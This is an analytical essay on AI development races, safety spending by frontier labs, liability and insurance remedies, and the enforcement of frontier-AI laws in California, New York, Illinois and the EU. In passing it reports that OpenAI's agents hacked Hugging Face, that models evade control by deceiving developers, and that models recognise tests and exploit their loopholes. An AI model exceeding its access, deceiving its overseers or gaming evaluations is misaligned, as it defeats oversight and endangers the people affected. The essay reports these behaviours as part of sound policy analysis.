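Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, they know each other's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score, which is capability minus safety, is 0.4. The runner-up can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, and it would rather have a small chance of winning safely than lose for certain. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. The runner-up could then only tie, and only by giving up safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. So the leader wins, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

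When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, halving e from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams or hostility can increase the danger. Surprisingly, more information can too, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead it is can work out how much safety it has to give up to stay there.

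The teams do not benefit from this. Averaged over all the possible capabilities, each team's expected payoff rises in proportion to the expected level of safety. Before they knew who was ahead, all the teams would therefore gain from a rule that made everyone safer. The windfall clause in the 2021 paper's title is a promise to share extraordinary profits. It also reduces the problem, because losing matters less to a team that will share in the winner's profits.

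The model has one race and one winner, whereas several AI developers now sell competing products. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has a less absolute version, in which three labs choose how fast to go by deciding how much of their compute to put into capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so each bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

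Most of the difference comes from commercial competition. At the pace labs set when racing, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Without competition, a lab would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the benefit.

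Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The model therefore cannot show that real labs race this hard, but it does show why a lab in such a race would keep going even when it knew the danger. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic has similarly told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

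People seem to behave this way in the laboratory too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This was a game with no real companies at stake, but the result is a reason to watch the developers in third or fourth place at least as closely as the leader.

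### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how this "Race to the Top" works in recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the Race to the Top as a way to counteract it.

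In the one-developer model, a good reputation lowers the net cost of safety. Suppose the company gets back 50 cents of every dollar it spends on safety, through customers who trust it more and recruits who will work for less. With $20 billion at stake, its best spending then doubles from $0.69 billion to $1.39 billion, and the chance of an accident halves to 2.5%. The limited-assets problem does not weaken this incentive, because the company benefits from its reputation before any accident happens.

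Customers can reward a company for safety only if they can see how safe it is. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and a developer that ignores safety gets nothing if it is found out. If cutting corners makes a developer twice as fast as its careful rival, it takes two-thirds of the market instead of half when it isn't caught. Its expected share is therefore larger than if it had been careful, unless the chance of being caught is at least one in four. Including the cost of precautions and any extra prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

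Insurance is another market pressure, because an insurer that can tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge the careful one less. But unless it is required to buy more, a company buys insurance to protect its own assets, so one with $20 billion has little reason to pay for $100 billion of cover.

The race to the top seems to have had some effect. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. In September, Anthropic committed to letting in embedded evaluators, and by the end of the month the White House accord was recommending similar steps to the whole industry. However, embedded evaluators cost a company little compared with delay. Anthropic would not slow down alone, and Amodei's September essay treated limits on speed as something companies had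 to coordinate, with government support. The race to the top therefore appears to spread practices that are visible and fairly cheap, while expensive ones still need a common rule.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to get other companies to improve their safety practices, which also pushes those companies to go faster. Mowshowitz believes that even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and writes that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

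### What developers actually spend

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes). Research and development driven by AI took about 12%.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. If the 6% from that July week was typical, safety research used very roughly $600 million of this at most. The true figure is probably well below that, because a large part of the compute serves customers. The estimate also excludes salaries and the cost of any delay. The hypothetical one-month delay in the arithmetic at the start of this section would cost about as much as three months of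 safety research at that upper limit.

Anthropic regards its figures as partly a product of competition, and wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. It also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Hours of chip use are easier to audit than a company's intentions, but someone still has to decide which hours were for safety.

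OpenAI's most visible spending on safety followed its agents' hack of Hugging Face. In August 2026, it announced that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its use of compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). It had also paused some training of its most advanced models, which Fortune reported lasted two weeks. Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's 20% is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because OpenAI's figure is the extra compute used to monitor AI systems at work, while Anthropic's is a share of research. But OpenAI's response does show that a developer can find a great deal of compute for safety at short notice once it has seen what can go wrong.

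### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had promised the same percentage for research. It set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team never got close to that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though its total use never approached the promised level. Tech Brew, summarizing a later investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

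In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The promise was also so vague that it would have been hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total coming in the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 without breaking its word. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let it count other teams' work.

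Even if OpenAI had provided the full 20%, it would soon have been a small share of the company's compute. The 20% applied to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its spending on compute has roughly tripled every year since, by You's estimate. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 compute budget is less than 1% of its 2026 budget.

### Four remedies

Governments could make developers spend more on safety by requiring it, paying for it, forcing them to insure against accidents, or making accidents more expensive for them. Applying any of these measures to every serious competitor would also help with the race between developers, because none would fall behind by complying. A legislature or a self-regulatory body with power over the whole industry could set the common rule.

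**A mandatory share.** *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, proposed that large technology companies should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. To meet that, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold, if its July figure is representative.

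Of the four, this is the easiest to satisfy on paper. A company could relabel instruction training as safety research, or give its safety team old chips that other teams don't want. To prevent this, Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every use of compute, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure, and developers would eventually be legally liable for false statements. With further safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to check a limit on capability research, which takes 64% of compute in their example. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to research without significant capability benefits.

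Even a genuine fivefold increase in safety spending might reduce risk less than one would hope. In Gan's race model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% of compute to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. That result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets, so five times the compute produces only about 1.6 times the learning. If extra compute helps safety research more than Gan assumes, a mandate would do more.

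It also matters what the company gives up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, when a regulator limits both the services customers may lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking it from customers, and doing most of the safety work early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A modest mandate could therefore reduce the risk without delaying any new capability, but the risk would remain far above the 4.1% that the labs achieve by slowing down together.

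**A subsidy.** In the one-developer model, the state could get the company with $20 billion in assets to spend the full $2.3 billion on safety by paying 80% of the bill. This would cost the state $1.84 billion, more than the $1.61 billion increase in safety spending, because the state would also be paying for work the company would have done anyway. The company's own contribution would fall from $0.69 billion to $0.46 billion. Society would still benefit overall, because expected harm would fall by $4 billion. But a developer can relabel other work as safety work to claim a subsidy as easily as it can to meet a quota, and taxpayers would be funding safety work at some of the richest companies in the world.

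**Compulsory insurance.** Requiring the developer to insure the whole $100 billion solves the limited-assets problem if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Each improvement in safety then lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm, so the developer again spends $2.3 billion on safety. If the insurer cannot see how careful the developer is and charges a flat premium, the developer bears none of the loss and saves nothing by being careful. It then spends nothing on safety, and the chance of an accident rises to 10%, twice what it was without insurance.

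A company could also comply on paper by buying a policy with a low limit or broad exclusions, or by insuring itself through a subsidiary that could never pay. The law would have to set the amount and terms of the cover and ensure that the insurer could pay. Insurers would also need to be able to judge the danger, and they have little past experience with a new kind of accident.

**Larger liability.** Courts could award more than the harm done, to make up for the cases in which the developer escapes. If a developer with $200 billion expects courts to hold it liable for a $100 billion accident half the time, its expected loss is $50 billion, and it spends $1.6 billion on safety. Doubling the damages restores the full $2.3 billion. For a company with $20 billion, doubling the damages changes nothing, since it was already going to lose everything. (The fines in SB 53, at most $1 million per violation,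 are far too small to matter in this calculation.)

A company cannot satisfy a liability rule with paperwork alone, because the rule applies when someone has been hurt. A developer can still limit what it would have to pay by putting its riskiest work into a company with few assets, unless the law lets victims sue the parent. Liability also does not remove the commercial reward for moving fast. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, without letting compliance shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in Amodei's essay, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

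## Enforcement by the state

Liability takes effect after an accident. A state can also act earlier by checking what companies do, and by fining them for risky conduct or stopping it, even if no one has been hurt yet. American and European laws on frontier AI already do some of this. The main dispute is whether officials should be able to stop a model's release.

### Before harm or after it

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) named four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the operators of a risky activity know more about it than the authorities do, whether they could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to administer. Lawsuits work well when operators are well informed, rich and easy to sue. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what an operator owns, or when victims could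 not trace it to the operator.

Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which seems to favor enforcement through the courts. A company that faces the full cost of an accident will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, without an official having to find it first. A poorly informed regulator might require a useless precaution. But governments have classified knowledge about weapons that developers lack, and they learn something from the models that companies voluntarily submit for testing.

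Whether a company can pay damages depends on the size of the accident. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay for an accident just large enough to count as a catastrophe under the American laws, but not for a pandemic. The threat of damages is therefore weakest for the accidents that legislators worry about most.

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may be able to use its logs to trace the agent to its developer. The victims of a pathogen made with a model's help would have to find the culprit, learn which model was involved and show that it made a difference.

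Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator pays its staff every year. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, because only a handful of firms have the computing power and money to compete, as CSIS notes, and a regulator would have few companies to watch. Delaying useful models is probably a bigger drawback of regulation than administrative cost, though the delay doesn't appear in any agency's budget.

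Some of these conditions therefore favor liability, and others favor regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concluded that it is generally best to use both, because regulators lack perfect information and liability is weaker when companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

The one-developer model from the previous section can show why the two work well together. Suppose a rich developer could cause an accident costing $200 billion and could pay for all of it. A poor developer could cause one costing $40 billion but could pay only $5 billion. The regulator knows these possibilities but cannot tell which developer is which, so any rule has to be the same for both. (The numbers are again invented.)

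| Arrangement | Rich developer's safety spending | Poor developer's safety spending | Total safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $3.0 billion | Nothing | $8.0 billion |
| One spending rule, no liability | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Liability plus a minimum of $1.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $6.4 billion |

With both tools, the regulator can set a minimum that suits the poor developer, and the threat of damages makes the rich one go beyond it. This works well only because the more dangerous developer can also pay. If a small company could cause the $200 billion accident, liability would do little to make it more careful, and the minimum would have to be much higher.

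### How the laws work

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all let the state penalize a developer before anyone is hurt. They differ greatly in how officials would discover a breach and what they could do about it. The table relies on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (which amended the RAISE Act) and the AI Act. The EU's reporting times come from its code of practice.

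| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, in more detail, and file a disclosure statement | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents |
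| How the state detects a breach | Developers' reports, whistleblowers, the public | Developers' reports, the public | Requests for documents, and the Commission's own tests of the model |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
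| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to block a release | None | Only if the developer has not filed its statement or paid its share of costs | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

California relies mostly on developers for its information. Its Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports they submit, and members of the public can also report incidents. Most kinds of incident are reportable only after someone has been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

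The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. A developer has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full versions for five years, so investigators may later be able to see the redacted parts. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

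From January 1, 2027, New York will have an office dedicated to frontier AI, funded by large developers. The time limit for reporting an incident starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by prolonging an internal inquiry. Victims cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This filing requirement is a little like a licence, but the Act does not make a release depend on whether the model is safe. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and people whom officials can contact, so a developer with a dangerous model could meet the requirement by completing the paperwork. The office can ask for additional information, which might make the statement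 more useful.

New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut both limits by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

**Illinois.** SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits. Large frontier developers will need one every year from 2028, as the same law firm explained in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test even if no employee complained and nobody was hurt, which makes the audits the strongest means of detection in any of the three states. The law also places duties on the evaluators. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Like the other two laws, SB 315 does not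 require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model.

**The European Union.** Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, get access to the model and evaluate it. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can also punish breaches. Developers do not need a license before releasing a model.

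Most leading developers have signed the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Where security allows, evaluators may also get a version with few safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still be able to carry it out. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other way and can expect more requests for information and access.

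The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, which could be an important limit. California's SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. So although Europe has stronger powers over models on the market, California may have the clearer claim to oversee a dangerous model that is never released.

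### What a fine is worth to a developer

The expected penalty for a breach is the fine multiplied by the chance that the developer is fined. For that to happen, someone has to notice the breach, the state has to bring a case, and the case has to succeed. A developer that cares only about money will break the rule if it gains more than the expected penalty.

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, or about $960 million a week, and its new model would raise revenue by a tenth. If, for simplicity, all the extra revenue counts as gain, each week of earlier release is worth roughly $100 million. Skipping a three-week test for biological weapons would then gain the developer about $300 million.

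SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which this company earns in about ten and a half minutes. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would keep $299 million of its $300 million gain. Europe's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for this company. That is enough to deter it if the chance of detection is above 20%, because the expected fine would then exceed the $300 million gain.

The next table assumes a 50% chance of detection. Its last column shows the longest delay the developer would accept to avoid the fine.

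| Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Longest delay the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $500,000 | 50 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | $1.5 million | 2.5 hours |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violation: $30 million | $15 million | 25 hours |
| AI Act: $1.5 billion | $750 million | 7.5 weeks |

New York's amendment cut its fines tenfold, but this made less difference than the size of the cut suggests, because even the original fines were less than the cost of a serious test. California could fine a company for many violations, but with a 50% chance of detection, it would take 600 violations to cancel out a $300 million gain for the company.

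These figures leave out some of what a developer stands to lose. A lawsuit brings bad publicity, and older laws may allow larger remedies than SB 53. In its suit against OpenAI, for example, California wants the company to give up profits. But giving up the gain is not enough to deter a developer that expects to be caught only half the time, since it would still keep half the gain on average. The table probably overstates the likely penalty under the AI Act, because $1.5 billion is the maximum and a regulator may hesitate to impose it for a first offense.

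If skipping precautions put the developer six months ahead, it would gain about $2.6 billion, and no fine in the table, even the European one, would deter it. The state would then need either much larger penalties or the power to stop the release.

### The dispute over blocking a release

California came close to adopting a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts consulted by CSIS said that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

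Early versions of California's SB 1047 let the state penalize a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow this power sharply and to drop a proposed agency, in a July 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. It argued that AI safety science was too new for officials to know which precautions worked, so the state might impose useless ones and discourage experiments with better ones. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a catastrophe followed. The quality of a company's plan would affect how much blame it bore.

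Legislators adopted many of these suggestions. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous.

Anthropic's letter relied on Shavell's knowledge condition, arguing that because companies knew more than the state, the state should wait for harm and let the threat of damages guide them. This argument is strong for accidents that a company could pay for and a court could trace to it, but weak for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because judging its safety plan only afterward cannot help the victims.

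By June 2026, Anthropic wanted the government to have the legal power to stop or deter the release of any model with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe. Its proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, and fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* describes an essay in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared the approach to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that the release of models that do not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed".

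Anthropic says faster progress changed the case for regulation. In 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A few years earlier, AI models could barely write code. Anthropic had supported the state transparency laws but now considered transparency alone insufficient. Amodei warned that serious biological risks and risks from autonomous AI might soon follow.

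This explains why Anthropic became more worried about waiting for harm, but it does not show that governments have become better at choosing precautions. The framework addresses that older concern about governments by leaving much of the testing to developers and independent evaluators, calling for safeguards against misuse of the power to block models, and letting governments start with a lighter approach while the evaluators gain experience. Stopping a model that failed a test also requires less knowledge from the state than telling a company how to make its model safe. Anthropic has therefore reversed its position on when the state should act, but has only partly reversed its position on what the state should decide.

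Competition may also have contributed. Four months before publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause because it did not want to stop while others went ahead. A government power to block releases would also apply to its competitors. Axios expected critics to accuse the company of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance. The high revenue and spending thresholds weaken that objection for start-ups, but a developer just above them would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with far less money.

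Whether blocking a model is worthwhile depends heavily on the tests. Suppose that delaying a model by a week costs its developer $100 million, as in the earlier example, and an accident would do $100 billion of harm. Ignoring users' losses, such as those of defenders who wanted the model to find flaws in their software, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is easy to achieve if the week allows time to finish a test that could reveal a real danger, but even a short delay is a waste if the test is useless. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities that precisely.

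The federal government can restrict a model without an AI safety law. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who are not US citizens, according to CSIS. A statute could set out in advance what evidence would justify such a restriction and how a company could challenge it.

### Senator Warner's bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has tried to require AI developers to give the federal government access to their models before release. In July he compared testing before release to safety standards for drugs and cars, and said the country could not rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

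One of his bills, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains how this would work. A board at the federal standards institute would develop tests to decide which models are covered based on what they can do, with no fixed computing threshold. Developers would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The agency could then send them guidance, but they would not have to follow it or wait for the tests to finish.

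The comparison with drug regulation suggests stronger powers than the bill provides. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, while an AI developer under the Secure AI Act could release a model even after being told it was dangerous. The government would still be better informed and could warn others, which may be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a few weeks' notice to fix their systems.

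A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the agency's guidance. The government would first have to give the developer notice and seven days to comply. The $50 billion developer in the earlier example gains about $14 million from each day of early release, so the minimum fine would be less than 1% of that gain. According to King & Spalding, the bill sets no maximum, and a court might impose much more.

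Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would require access 45 days before release. On September 29, 2026, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Because one objection was enough, the result does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing it.

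At $100 million a week, a 45-day wait would cost the example developer up to about $640 million, compared with $300 million for 21 days. The developer would lose much less if it could give the government access while still running its own tests. The longer period is easier to justify if the government has tests that need the time and can act on a bad result.

### Federal law and state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Congress can say which state laws it is displacing, or courts can infer preemption from a conflict. Congress can also set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which bars them from doing so.

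By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing the states' rules on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the Trump administration's attempts to weaken state AI laws by other means. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules implicitly displace laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

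The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. EPIC has a good argument about the executive order, since a president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state but cannot repeal its statutes. The commission's theory would hold only if a court found a real conflict. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had decided the cases.

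Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of state rules, and that one large state should not in effect set policy for the country. The patchwork argument is fairly strong for AI law as a whole, because states have introduced hundreds of bills. It is weaker for frontier safety, because New York amended its law to match California's more closely and a developer can satisfy the different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. Both states also let their officials accept federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules and then broke them would also violate state law.

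Proposals have differed in what states would get in return for giving up their laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It included audits by organizations licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The audits would go beyond what California and New York require, but the fine would deter violations no better than SB 53's.

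Senators discussed a more substantial exchange. A September draft would have overridden state AI laws while giving AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In June, Anthropic said that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework, and only on the safety matters that the federal law covers.

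Obernolte and Trahan's proposal became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so it would probably not prevent suits that rely on them, such as California's against OpenAI.

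On November 19, Trahan called for a federal floor instead. State laws that protect people better than the federal law would stay in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. For example, if Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If a state law had a shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident, someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the same month the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

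## Whether regulators know enough to enforce

The power to fine a developer or block its model does little good if officials cannot tell which models are dangerous. The strongest argument against state enforcement has three premises:

1. Enforcing a safety duty well takes detailed knowledge of the model.
2. The companies have that knowledge.
3. The state cannot get it in time to act on it.

If all three are true, even a diligent regulator will miss real dangers and penalize harmless conduct, so the work is better left to the companies.

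### What an enforcer needs to know

Some enforcement takes very little technical knowledge. Any careful reader can see that a developer reported an incident after the 15-day limit, or released a model without the risk tiers it had promised in its framework. But judging whether a test for biological weapons was hard enough takes a specialist.

Enforcing the American state laws mostly requires easy checks. Lawyers and careful readers in the state agencies can do many of them, but they would probably not notice if a safety test was too easy to reveal any problems.

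Other duties are hard for anyone to enforce because nobody has defined them well enough. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went line by line through a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework would have developers evaluate their models for loss of control and for progress toward recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreed way to measure either. It also never defines "severe risk", a term on which several of its provisions depend. Khan notes a similar problem with a law on reporting cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

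The second premise is about half right, because companies know much more than officials about how they built and tested their models but often don't know how dangerous the models are. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This undermines a company's own tests as much as a regulator's.

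Khan notes that officials would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use their classified knowledge of weapons in testing models, and that these do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and the developers' talent. The government and the developers therefore each have part of what is needed to judge a model for a danger such as biological weapons.

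### Staff, money and pay

Whether the state can get the rest in time depends largely on whom it can hire. The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any of these bodies. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. If the safety unit watched only the five or so developers that Khan counts at the frontier, it would have about eight people for each.

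The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 staff between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the two units needed at least 200.

The new posts are not especially attractive. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts depend on next year's budget, and contracts initially last one year, with a maximum of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass an entrance test. In 2025 the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring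 struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

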